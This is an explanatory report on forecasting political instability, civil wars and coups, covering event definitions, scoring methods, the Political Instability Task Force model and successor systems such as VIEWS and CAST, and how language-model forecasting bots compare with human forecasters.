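# Risks of using language models to forecast political instability and state collapse

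## What instability forecasts predict and how they are scored

A political instability forecast estimates the chance that a country will suffer a civil war, a coup or a comparable breakdown within a set period. A typical forecast might give a country a 7 percent chance of a civil war starting within twelve months. Governments have commissioned statistical forecasts since the 1990s, and aid agencies and companies now use them too. Some newer systems rely on language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Evaluating a forecast requires a definition of the event, such as what counts as a civil war, and a method for scoring a probability against something that either happens or doesn't.

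### What counts as instability

Political instability covers civil war, coups, violent or abrupt regime change, and mass killing by a state. Forecasting projects define it differently. Some require a minimum number of deaths, some look for a government that can no longer keep order, and some count political upheaval without any violence. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) takes its list of events from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars who advised the US government. It pools the task force's four kinds of event into one because each was too rare to model well alone. The pooled forecast therefore doesn't show which kind of event to expect. Of the onsets in the data, 42 percent involved a regime change for the worse and 41 percent an ethnic war, so an embassy that prepares for a coup after a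 correct "instability" warning may face an ethnic war instead.

State collapse is the extreme case, in which a government loses the ability to rule its territory. Under the Task Force's codebook, *PITF* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2017), a state has collapsed when its government cannot effectively govern at least half of the country.

For coups, many researchers use political scientists Powell and Thyne's definition: an illegal and open attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting leader. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Because the attempt must be open, the definition excludes conspiracies that are never carried out. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center includes them, and they make up 281 of its 1,161 coup events since 1945. If a forecaster predicts a coup and the police then arrest a ring of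 plotting colonels, the forecast is correct under the Cline Center's data but wrong under Powell and Thyne's.

Onset means the start of violence or instability in a country that was at peace. Escalation means a rise in violence where a conflict is already under way, and it needs its own threshold. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted an escalation when deaths over 30 days exceeded 130 percent of their recent level. Onset is much harder to forecast because recent fighting is a strong predictor of next month's fighting, and a peaceful country has no recent fighting to base a forecast on.

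Whether a forecast of instability proves correct can depend heavily on its wording, as Iran showed in the first half of 2026. Mass protests broke out as the currency collapsed, and in January RAND, a US research institute, cited estimates that 3,000 protesters and nearly 150 government personnel had been killed. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reported on 9 March that American intelligence had thought regime change unlikely in either a short or a long war. By then Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his late father as supreme leader, and the regime stayed in power. *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (Arab News, 2026) reported that the betting site Polymarket put the regime's chance of survival at 59 percent on the day of the attack and 99 percent in early June.

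Now suppose that a forecaster in December 2025 had given a high probability to serious trouble in Iran by the end of May:

- If the forecast was "the regime falls", it was wrong.
- If it was "a coup", it was wrong as well, since foreign air forces are not insiders of the state.
- If it was "a revolutionary war" in the Task Force's sense, it was probably right. The codebook asks for organised challengers who want to overthrow the government, 1,000 people mobilised on each side and 1,000 deaths, and it includes deaths from repression. The doubtful point is how organised the protesters were.
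- If it was "an armed conflict" in the sense of UCDP, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, the protests alone might not qualify. That definition requires armed force between two parties, at least one of them a government, and 25 battle deaths in a year. The American and Israeli attack, a conflict between states, would meet it easily.

The forecaster's view of Iran is the same in all four cases. Research on the causes of civil war has the same weakness. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl compiled their own list of civil wars from 1945 to 2016, used it to rerun several published studies, and found that some important results depended heavily on how civil war was coded.

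### From an event to a forecast and back

A forecast is one link in a chain, and things can go wrong at every link:

1. Something happens and somebody reports it. Gunmen attack a district town, and a local paper runs the story, or no paper does.
2. Coders or software turn the report into data: a row with a date, a place, the attackers and the number of dead.
3. A model turns the data into a probability. The risk of civil war within a year goes from 3 percent to 8.
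4. An analyst or official acts on the probability. An embassy sends staff home, an aid agency moves grain, or a minister reads the memo and does nothing.
5. The action changes events. The grain calms the district, or the evacuation frightens investors and weakens the government, and the next round of reports comes from a changed country.

A language model can be used at three stages of forecasting. It can code news reports into event data, estimate the probability itself, and write the assessment that the official reads. A coding error affects every model that later uses the data, while a bad probability affects one forecast. A badly written assessment can mislead the official even when the probability is sound, for instance by confidently attributing a risk score to tribal rivalry when a statistical model derived it from infant mortality and the type of government.

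### Event data

Event data are records of individual protests, battles and attacks. Two sources dominate, and they work in opposite ways.

Trained researchers at ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, read local, national and international sources in more than 75 languages, and ACLED publishes the results every week after several rounds of internal review. Each entry records a single event at a named place on a single day. A battle needs no minimum number of deaths, and a protest needs only three people. When reports of a death toll conflict, the coders take the most conservative figure. When there is no information they enter zero, so a zero can mean either that nobody died or that the number of deaths is unknown. ACLED does not define which events add up to a war, so a forecaster who uses its data has to supply a definition.

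GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, uses software to assign each event a type and an intensity score. According to the University of North Texas Libraries, it monitors broadcast, print and web news in over 100 languages, and its event records go back to 1979. The UK's statistics office, ONS, notes that the score depends only on the event's type, so every "military attack; clash; assault" gets −10, whatever the context. One news event can also produce several rows, one for each pair of actors and each event code, so Nemkova counted distinct web addresses instead of rows. In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight apologised after using GDELT to map kidnappings in Nigeria. The map showed a suspicious number around the capital because GDELT puts an event at the centre of the country when a report names no precise place, and in Nigeria that point lies in the capital's territory.

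GDELT is fast, cheap and noisy, while ACLED is slower and more careful, but even careful data depend on who is reporting. After a newspaper that ACLED relied on in the Mexican state of Chiapas stopped reporting, ACLED used a different paper in June 2026 to fill the gap back to October 2024. ACLED (2026) warned users that the new paper reports political violence at a higher rate than the old one. A model that doesn't account for the change of newspaper could treat the higher rate as a rise in violence. Differences in coverage between countries are far larger.

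Careful coders also disagree with one another. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths, about 81 percent of the violent deaths it counted there, which implies a total of about 8,300. *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg 2025) puts UCDP's count at almost 19,000, more than twice as many, but UCDP could identify only 110 of the dead as civilians. It lists most of the rest as unknown because the sources rarely show whether a victim belonged to a gang. UCDP also classifies this violence as fighting between armed groups and attacks on civilians, not as conflict involving a government. Öberg directs UCDP and was answering criticism from ACLED's side, so neither party is neutral, but his advice to choose the dataset that measures what you want to know is sensible. Forecasts of civil war in Mexico and of more killing there, for example, need different data.

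### How a language model arrives at a probability

A statistical model computes its probability from a table of past cases, while a language model works with text. It is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then trained further to answer questions. When a user asks for the chance of a coup in Niger this year, the model typically writes out some reasoning and then a number, by the same process that produces all its other sentences. Developers can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, or ask the question many times and average the answers. None of these procedures guarantees that "20 percent" means one time in five, and only testing can show whether it does. The training text also ends at a cutoff date, so the answer may not take last month's mutiny into account. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software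 searches news or databases for recent material and places it before the question. This supplies current facts, but the answer still depends on how the model uses them. Nemkova separated the two by running the same questions twice, once with only the name of the country and the 30-day window, and once with the previous three months of ACLED event counts.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast starts from the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all cases. Baillie and colleagues found 109 onsets of instability in 5,421 country-years between 1976 and 2017 (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That is a base rate of 2.0 percent, equivalent to 4 onsets among 200 countries in a year. The rate can change over time. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946. Although active conflicts are not onsets, a forecaster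 today might reasonably start a little above the historical rate.

With a base rate this low, plain accuracy is a terrible measure. A forecaster who says "no war" 200 times is right 98 percent of the time and has told nobody anything. Suppose instead that an early-warning system flags 20 of the 200 countries, and that 3 of the 4 wars start in flagged countries. It gets 18 countries wrong (17 false alarms and 1 missed war), so its accuracy is only 91 percent, yet it is obviously the more useful of the two. Two other measures bring that out:

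- Precision is the share of warnings that the event follows. Here it is 3 out of 20, or 15 percent.
- Recall is the share of events that a warning preceded. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, calculated as twice their product divided by their sum. For the invented system, with precision of 0.15 and recall of 0.75, F1 is 2 × 0.15 × 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.25. F1 stays close to the lower of the two values, so a system cannot get a good score from high recall alone.

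F1 depends on the base rate. In the imaginary world above, a forecaster who always says "yes" has a precision of 2 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of about 0.04. In Nemkova's test, deaths escalated in 132 of 660 cases, a base rate of 20 percent, and the same strategy scores 0.33. An F1 of 0.33 would be impressive for predicting new wars, but in that test a forecaster can get it by always saying "yes", so an F1 score means little without the base rate.

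Calculating precision and recall also requires a cutoff, the probability at which a forecast counts as a warning. Lowering it from 10 percent to 5 catches more wars but usually raises more false alarms, and the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Baillie and colleagues avoided choosing a cutoff by measuring the area under the curve that precision and recall trace as the cutoff moves. Their one-year model scored 0.108, where a random ranking of countries would score roughly the base rate, about 0.02, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

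The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities themselves. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better. A forecaster who said 80 percent before a coup scores 0.04, and one who said 80 percent before a quiet year scores 0.64. When events are rare, even uninformative forecasts can get low scores. In the world of 200 countries and 4 wars, giving every country 2 percent scores 0.0196, although this forecast contains no information about any particular country. A forecaster who gives 50 percent to 8 countries, including all 4 that go to war, and 0 percent to the rest scores 0.01. The second forecast is far more useful, but the scores differ by less than 0.01, so it is fairer to compare them in relative terms, by which the second forecaster's error is about half the first's.

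Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says 10 percent on 50 occasions and the event follows on about 5 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it follows on 12, the forecasts were too low. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who says 2 percent for every country is perfectly calibrated if 2 percent is the overall rate. It is also slow to check. The 109 onsets in Baillie and colleagues' data average two or three a year worldwide, so five years of live forecasts would cover about 13. That is too few to distinguish a system whose 10 percent forecasts come true 10 percent of the time from one whose 10 percent forecasts come true 15 percent of the time.

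## The Political Instability Task Force and the systems that followed

In 1994, at the request of Vice President Al Gore, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) assembled a group of academics to study whether anyone could predict years in advance which governments were heading for civil war or collapse. The group began as the State Failure Task Force and later became the Political Instability Task Force. An early model used three predictors (infant mortality, openness to trade and the level of democracy) and classified about two thirds of past cases correctly. In 2010, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, presented the group's best-known model and reported over 80 percent accuracy two years ahead. The CIA funded the work, but the data came from open sources and the method appeared in an academic journal, so outsiders could check both.

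### How the 2010 model works

The authors first needed a list of onsets. They covered every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 through 2003 and counted three kinds of event:

- Civil wars, ethnic or revolutionary, with at least 1,000 deaths in total and at least 100 a year.
- Adverse regime changes. Most of these are falls of six or more points within three years on the 21-point scale of Polity, an academic dataset that scores countries' political institutions from full autocracy to full democracy. The authors also included collapses of central authority, radical revolutions and contested break-ups such as Yugoslavia's.
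- Genocides and politicides, in which a state tries to destroy an ethnic group or its political opponents.

Peaceful transitions to democracy don't count as instability. Because one kind of instability often leads to another, the task force merged events less than five years apart into a single episode. This left 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9 percent. Half of the episodes included several kinds of event.

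Because there were so few onsets, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method from medicine. Researchers who study a rare cancer compare patients with similar people who don't have the disease, because following a million healthy people would be impractical. For an African country that became unstable in 1969, for example, Goldstone and colleagues randomly picked three sub-Saharan countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four as they were in 1967. They did this for the 117 onsets with usable data, which gave 351 stable controls, and drew the controls three times to check that the results didn't depend on which countries were picked.

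Matching by region and year stops the model from scoring well just by ranking Africa above Europe. It also makes the task artificial in one respect, because every control had to remain stable for four years after the year of the data. The sample therefore excludes countries that were stable at the time but broke down soon afterwards.

The task force then tested many candidate predictors and kept four. The most powerful is regime type, which has five categories built from two parts of the Polity data: how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people compete in politics. The most dangerous category is a partial democracy with factionalism, in which polarised blocs pursue narrow interests in national politics and refuse to compromise. The paper's examples are Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup. The other predictors are infant mortality, armed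 conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds of onset multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
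| Conflict in four or more neighbours | Conflict in fewer | 22.0 |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | 25th percentile | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 |

These are odds ratios, and the baseline risk they multiply may be tiny. If a full autocracy had a 0.2 percent chance of an onset, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism would have a chance of about 7 percent. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for factionalism runs from 13.5 to 101, and the one for neighbours in conflict runs from 3.4 to 142.

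Scholars had linked instability to ethnic diversity, oil exports, inequality and economic growth, but none of the measures tested improved the forecasts once the model included the four predictors. A neural network did no better than the simple regression. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders consider low-level violence when they decide whether a country is factional, so the model partly uses violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of unrest, and the effect of regime type barely changed. That is a decent answer to the objection, although it depends on how well those measures capture the violence the coders had in mind.

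### What 80 percent accuracy means

The regression gives each country-year a score. To turn scores into warnings, the researchers chose the cutoff at which the model misclassified onsets and controls at about the same rate. At that cutoff, it correctly classified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the controls.

In the real world, with 160 countries and a 2 percent base rate, about 3 countries have an onset of instability in a given year and about 157 don't. With 80 percent accuracy on both groups, the model catches 2 or 3 of the onsets and wrongly flags about 31 of the stable countries. An official therefore receives a list of about 34 countries, of which 2 or 3 will break down, a precision of about 8 percent.

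The paper's own data support this. It reports how well the model would have forecast onsets from 1995 to 2004 if an analyst had fitted it each year using only earlier data, ranked every eligible country, and treated the top fifth as warnings. The table compares these results with those from the matched sample, where a quarter of the cases are onsets by design.

| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
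|---|---|---|
| Onsets with a warning | 94 | 18 |
| Onsets without a warning | 23 | 3 |
| Stable cases with a warning | 64 | 233 |
| Stable cases without a warning | 287 | 992 |
| Recall | 80% | 86% |
| Precision | 59% | 7% |

The error rates are nearly the same in both columns, but precision falls from 59 percent to 7 percent because stable countries are much more common in the world than in the sample. The model's overall accuracy is 81 percent, lower than the 98 percent a forecaster would achieve by never warning of instability.

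The model is still useful. Over those ten years, 7.2 percent of the flagged country-years led to an onset, against 0.3 percent of the rest, so the risk was about 24 times as high in flagged country-years. That makes the model a good way to choose 25 countries a year for a closer look, but a warning is a very poor reason to evacuate an embassy, because about 93 percent of flagged country-years had no onset.

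The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng had criticised the task force's earlier figures in 2001, in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*. They found that errors of method had made the forecast probabilities too large, biased the causal conclusions and exaggerated the forecasting performance. They corrected these errors, and considered the group's data on state failure the best in existence.

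The problem with the probabilities comes from the matched design. A model fitted to a sample in which one case in four is an onset will treat 25 percent as a normal risk. The correction multiplies each country's odds by the real odds of an onset divided by the odds in the sample:

(0.019 / 0.981) ÷ (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 0.058

After adjustment, a country with a 50 percent risk in the matched sample has a risk of about 5.5 percent, because its odds fall from 1 to 0.058. Goldstone and colleagues cited King and Zeng and made this adjustment before they ranked countries. The same caution applies to their finding that 87 percent of the matched-sample cases in the highest tenth of estimated risk went on to have an onset. In the 1995–2004 exercise, the highest tenth contained about 125 country-years and 14 onsets, a rate of 11 percent.

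### Whether the accuracy lasted

The 1995–2004 exercise was only partly a test on unseen data. The analyst fitted the model's coefficients on earlier years alone, but the authors had already chosen its four predictors by searching data that ran to 2003, which covered most of the decade's 21 onsets. Only four onsets were new to the model, because the authors added them to the list in a later update. The model put three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases is a very small sample.

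In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested the model with more years of data. Its predictive power varied a lot over time, peaked in 1995–2004, the same period used in the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. They found that the Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies that the model rates as fairly safe, did not alone explain the decline. The team also found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and another of armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

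This finding is serious for anyone who buys a forecast because of the model's past score. A model can pass a fair test and still lose its advantage over the next ten years.

### VIEWS, CAST, Conflict Forecast and CoupCast

The task force's model estimates the yearly risk of instability from conditions that change slowly. Most newer systems update every month or every week, and many forecast the amount of violence instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

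VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a joint project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). It forecasts deaths in conflicts that involve at least one government. According to PRIO, the forecasts run from 1 to 36 months ahead, for whole countries and for squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East. VIEWS combines several machine-learning models, whose inputs include past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions.

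PRIO (2025) forecast that the most deaths in 2026 would be in Ukraine (28,300), Palestine and Israel (7,700) and Sudan (4,300). Ukraine had already had 59,600 recorded deaths in 2025 when the forecast came out. Such a gap is partly deliberate, because the forecast averages over possible futures, including some with a ceasefire. It can therefore be well below the number of deaths that would occur if a war continued.

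PRIO also reports that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. These results are hard to judge because PRIO gives no comparison. Wars tend to last, so simply listing the previous year's ten deadliest countries would also get many of them right.

Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) report a worse score for VIEWS in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, which tests it against their own model and several others on August 2024 to July 2025. Across the small squares, VIEWS explained on average 17 percent of the variation in deaths, compared with 25 percent for Prophet, an off-the-shelf program for extending trends, and 58 percent for their own model. There are two reasons to discount this result. The researchers were promoting a rival to VIEWS, and they scored every model on all the deaths UCDP records, including gang wars and attacks on civilians, whereas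 VIEWS's standard forecasts cover only conflicts involving a government.

The new model was far ahead in most months of the test, but in the seventh, the worst month, it, VIEWS and an older kind of neural network all had an average error of about 50 deaths per grid square. The measure squares each error before averaging, so a few huge misses dominate it. A forecaster could be perfect on all but one of the 13,110 grid squares, miss that one by about 5,700 deaths, and get the same 50. The deadliest grid square of the year, on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, had 8,814 deaths.

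The Conflict Alert System (CAST), ACLED's forecasting tool, predicts events instead of deaths. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, it forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province for the next six four-week periods, with new forecasts every week. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Most of its inputs come from ACLED's own records, including last month's violence, violence in neighboring areas, which armed groups are active, and recent ceasefires. Others, such as infant mortality, population and measures of political institutions, describe background conditions. A final step adjusts the forecasts so that province totals add up to country totals, and country totals to the world total.

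ACLED (2025) had forecast 14,583 violent events worldwide for May 2025. The actual number was 1,184 higher, an error of 8 percent. The error in a world total understates the errors for individual countries, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. CAST forecast too few events in India, Palestine and Ukraine and too many in Iraq. Of the countries and territories with at least 20 events that month, only five had counts within 5 percent of the forecast.

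Conflict Forecast, by the economists Mueller and Rauh, predicts conflict partly from newspaper articles. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* describes how they ran 3.8 million articles through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, without predefined topics. One group might be about courts, another about trade or soldiers. The news about a country in a given month is then summarized as the share devoted to each topic. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, combines these shares with the country's conflict history. The trees tend to split on conflict history first and news afterwards, so the same topic can affect the forecast differently depending on whether the country has just had a war. Several topics lower the estimated risk, and these matter more when the country has been at peace. The system depends on press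 coverage of a country, and on the press being fairly free.

Forecasting coups requires different inputs again, because coups depend on a small number of people. CoupCast, which the One Earth Future foundation in Colorado started and researchers at the University of Central Florida later continued, estimated the chance of a coup attempt in each country each month. It used facts about the leader, such as age, time in office and military background, as well as election timing, recent coups and rainfall. These change much faster than infant mortality, which helps predict when a coup might happen. Still, if the world has six coup attempts a year, the average country's monthly risk is about 0.25 percent, and a country with twenty times that risk would have no attempt in about 19 months out of 20. The public data behind CoupCast stop in 2021, so there is no recent record to judge.

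### Why new wars are so hard to forecast

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) found that models using only recent fighting to predict the next month's fighting matched or beat more complicated ones. Adding data on structural conditions such as wealth or institutions often improved the forecasts little or made them worse.

Recent violence helps forecast further violence in places that already have some, and these places account for almost all of the deaths. This is consistent with the task force's four predictors being nearly all structural, because the task force was forecasting something different. It left out countries already in an episode of instability and forecast which of the remaining ones would enter one. Almost none of those countries had recent violence, so recent violence can't identify the few that will become unstable.

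*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reviews an earlier competition in which research teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. Most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change, and even very sophisticated ones failed to anticipate wars in previously peaceful places. A no-change forecast misses every outbreak by definition, but it does well because 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of the monthly figures for small grid squares have a death count of zero, and peace usually continues.

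The new challenge drew 24 entries from 13 teams and asked for a range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a single number, because the same average can describe very different risks. An average of 1.2 deaths could describe a district that is certain to have one death and has a one-in-five chance of a second, or a district with a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 120. Only the second district needs a warning. Two of the entries, though, use only each country's own record of deaths, and one of them can't predict an outbreak, according to its summary.

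VIEWS's forecast of the ten deadliest countries in 2026, for example, did not include Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. Whether Iran ends the year among the ten will depend on UCDP's count, but this sort of war is hard to predict from a long record of past violence. Few other methods would have done well either, because a handful of people in Washington and Jerusalem made the decision to attack.

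ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025) urged colleagues to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". It defended short-term warnings based on current patterns and distinguished them from predictions of new wars one to thirty years ahead. CAST fits that view, since it emphasises the continuation and escalation of violence as well as its onset. The argument is convenient for ACLED, which sells short-term warnings, but the scores support it. However, a government hoping to prevent a war needs predictions of new wars.

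### How past violence spreads over the map

Relying on recent violence has a drawback even where a war is already under way. Models usually include violence in neighbouring places, because fighting spreads, so their maps blur the predicted risk around every recent attack.

*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares of about 3,000 square kilometres. Only 7 squares had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 were false alarms.

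The usual way of scoring forecasts, by squared error, encourages this blurring. Suppose an attack will kill 10 people in one of five neighbouring squares, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who puts all 10 deaths in one square has a one-in-five chance of an error of 0 and otherwise gets 200 (10² where the attack didn't happen plus 10² where it did), for an average of 160. A forecaster who puts 2 deaths in each square always gets 80 (8² in the square that was hit plus 2² in each of the other four). The second forecaster scores better, despite being wrong about every square.

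Schincariol's own model, ShapeFinder, searches the historical record for earlier conflicts whose violence had a similar shape in space and time, and bases its forecast on what happened next. It forecast that 8 squares on the same border would each have more than seven deaths, and 7 did. VIEWS tunes its model for forecasts up to 36 months ahead, which puts it at some disadvantage over six months.

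ShapeFinder forecasts only for zones that had deaths in at least two nearby squares during the previous year. It drops isolated squares because they saw further conflict only 13 percent of the time. The map therefore gains detail only where there has already been fighting, and a town with no recent deaths gets no forecast.

### The dispute over the United States

In September 2026, *Scored on the CIA's Instability Model* (Armitage, 2026) argued that the case for states leaving the union is growing stronger. It also claimed that the task force's model puts the United States in its highest-risk category for civil war, coup or collapse. The next day, Crosscheck's *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category* (2026) rated that claim "Mixed". The fact-checkers agreed that the CIA had funded the model and that the United States met the highest-risk criteria in 2020,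 but pointed out that academics, not the CIA, had done the scoring.

Only the headline of Armitage's essay suggests a CIA finding. The essay explains that the law bars the CIA from studying the United States, that the political scientist Barbara Walter, a former member of the task force, scored the country on her own, and that Armitage then repeated the exercise with newer data.

The scoring relies mostly on Polity. In 2016 its coders reclassified American political competition from competitive to factional, which lowered the country's score from 10 to 8, and in 2020 they lowered it to 5. When Goldstone and colleagues published their model, they described all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as full democracies, so the downgrades moved the United States into a different category.

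"Highest-risk category" describes only the regime type, though, which is one of four predictors. The United States has two land neighbours, so it can't have four in conflict, and its infant mortality is low by world standards. Both facts lower the estimate considerably. BNN Bloomberg's *Threat of US civil unrest is low but rising, analysis finds* (2024) reported an analysis that adapted the task force's approach and put the chance of civil unrest in the United States within a year at 2.9 percent. That was the third highest among the G20 economies and more than double the figure for Canada, Germany or Australia. It is also not far above 1.9 percent, the rate at which instability began across all countries in the task force's data.

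The data are also a problem, because Polity stopped scoring after 2020 and Armitage filled the gap with other indices. On one of these, from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, the United States fell from 20th to 51st in the world in a single year. A fall that large may be alarming, but nobody fitted the 2010 model to V-Dem's index, so the model's odds ratios don't carry over to it. The model had also lost accuracy, as Bowlsby and colleagues found, and this happened before anyone used it on the United States of 2026.

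*Is the United States Headed Toward a Civil War?* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the risk of civil war in 2025 as negligible and lone gunmen who provoke one another on social media as the greater danger. This is compatible with a 2.9 percent estimate for a broader category of unrest, which justifies neither the headline nor complete confidence in the country's stability.

### The American programmes that closed

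The US government has meanwhile dismantled much of what it built to use such forecasts. In 2025 the Trump administration decided to disband the State Department's Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which grew out of an office that George W. Bush created after the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. It also dismantled USAID, the government's main foreign aid agency.

The bureau ran the Instability Monitoring and Analysis Platform. *New data platform allows real-time conflict analysis at US State Department* (Welsh, 2020) described it as an internal website, launched in September 2019, that any of the department's 75,000 staff could open. It combined data on election violence, the risk of atrocities, destabilising protests and extremism, most of it no more than a week old. Diplomats abroad could ask the platform's analysts for a report on a particular problem. Before that, the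 department had collected such data piecemeal from intelligence agencies, universities and think tanks.

Mongan argues against the closure in *The End of CSO*, writing as an insider who worked in the bureau and its predecessor from 2005 until retiring in 2025. Mongan says that no other part of the department had the specific job of thinking through conflict missions, and that the bureau's skills, such as planning and quick, flexible spending, are hard to rebuild after the people leave. The bureau had also been doing the data analysis and planning for ten countries under the Global Fragility Act, a conflict prevention law that Trump signed in his first term and that still needs someone to carry it out.

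The task force's public side had already shrunk. George Mason University's *Political Instability Task Force* page records that the university housed the group's data and analysis until Jack Goldstone left in 2012, and refers readers to the Center for Systemic Peace, the organisation behind Polity, for later work. The closure of the State Department bureau also affects work outside the government, because the bureau had helped fund ACLED, whose event data CAST and many academic models depend on.

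## How language models forecast unrest, and how accurate they are

The task force's model forecasts only one outcome, using four predictors, whereas a language model will answer almost any question from almost any text. An analyst can ask whether Chad will have a coup attempt before the end of June, whether the presidential guard would join in, and how a cut in army pay would change the odds. On general questions about world events, the best of these systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast the outbreak of wars and coups, and most of it comes from tests of models that newer ones have since surpassed.

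### From a question to a probability

The crudest method is to type the question into a chatbot and take the number that comes back. The systems near the top of forecasting competitions surround one or more language models with software that works through a series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) outlines the sequence that the company Cassi AI uses. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that holds tournaments for bots, has published the instructions it gives to its own. For the question about Chad, such a system would do roughly this:

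1. Split the question. A language model turns it into smaller ones (does the government owe the army wages, is an election due, who commands the guard?) and writes search queries for them.
2. Search for evidence. Software sends the queries to news services and search engines, then filters out old or irrelevant pages. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, runs several searches in parallel and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question. Systems that search again after reading the first results tend to beat those that search once, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*.
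3. Draft reasons. Metaculus's instructions ask the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". They also tell it to give the status quo extra weight.
4. Give a probability. The last line of the answer is a number from 0 to 100.
5. Average. The system repeats the process several times, or with several models, and takes the mean or the median. At Cassi AI, a further language model reads all the reasoning and produces the final forecast.
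6. Correct the calibration. If events that the system rated at 80 percent have happened only 60 percent of the time, the software turns an 80 into a 60.

Calibration is the step least suited to rare events. The correction is fitted to questions that have already resolved, and hardly any of those concern the start of a war or a coup, so in practice a forecast about Chad is corrected using results from elections and company earnings. Most winning bots also cap extreme probabilities to avoid a huge penalty when a confident answer is wrong, but the cap makes coup forecasts less accurate. A bot whose monthly forecasts never go below 1 percent would predict at least 24 coup attempts a year across 200 countries, four times the six in the CoupCast example.

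### What a language model adds and what it gives up

A language model can read a decree, a union's strike notice or a general's speech, whereas a statistical model can use only information that somebody has turned into a variable. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI agent that worked through Amharic PDFs from Ethiopia's election board to answer a question in a forecasting competition. De Neufville works with the company that built the agent, but the ability to read such documents is a real advantage for any country whose politics rarely reaches English-language news. He also notes that agents can't open some web pages that people can, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

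Language models are also attractive because they give reasons for their forecasts. An analyst who knows the country can read those reasons and spot errors, such as a reference to a general who retired last year. But the reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at its probability, and they can be sensible even when the probability is bad.

*ForecastAgentSearch* (Cai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding expertise by picking a few specialist agents for each question, for example on oil markets or Israeli politics, and having a coordinator compare their evidence when they disagree. The paper reports no results.

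Language model forecasts are less stable than regression forecasts. The task force's regression gives the same number each time it is run on the same data for a country, and when the number changes, anyone can see which predictor moved. A language model's wording varies randomly from run to run, its searches return different pages from week to week, and the company behind it may update or retire it. GreeneiBot2 depends on several commercial services. If its estimate for Chad went from 4 percent in March to 9 percent in April, the cause might be something in Chad or a change to one of those services.

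### Results against human forecasters

The cleanest comparison of bots with professional forecasters comes from FutureEval, Metaculus's series of tournaments. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Ten professionals answered 99 of them, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another.

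The score is logarithmic and compares the probabilities that the teams gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point gap means, roughly, that the winning team's probability for that outcome was a fifth higher on average.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
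| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

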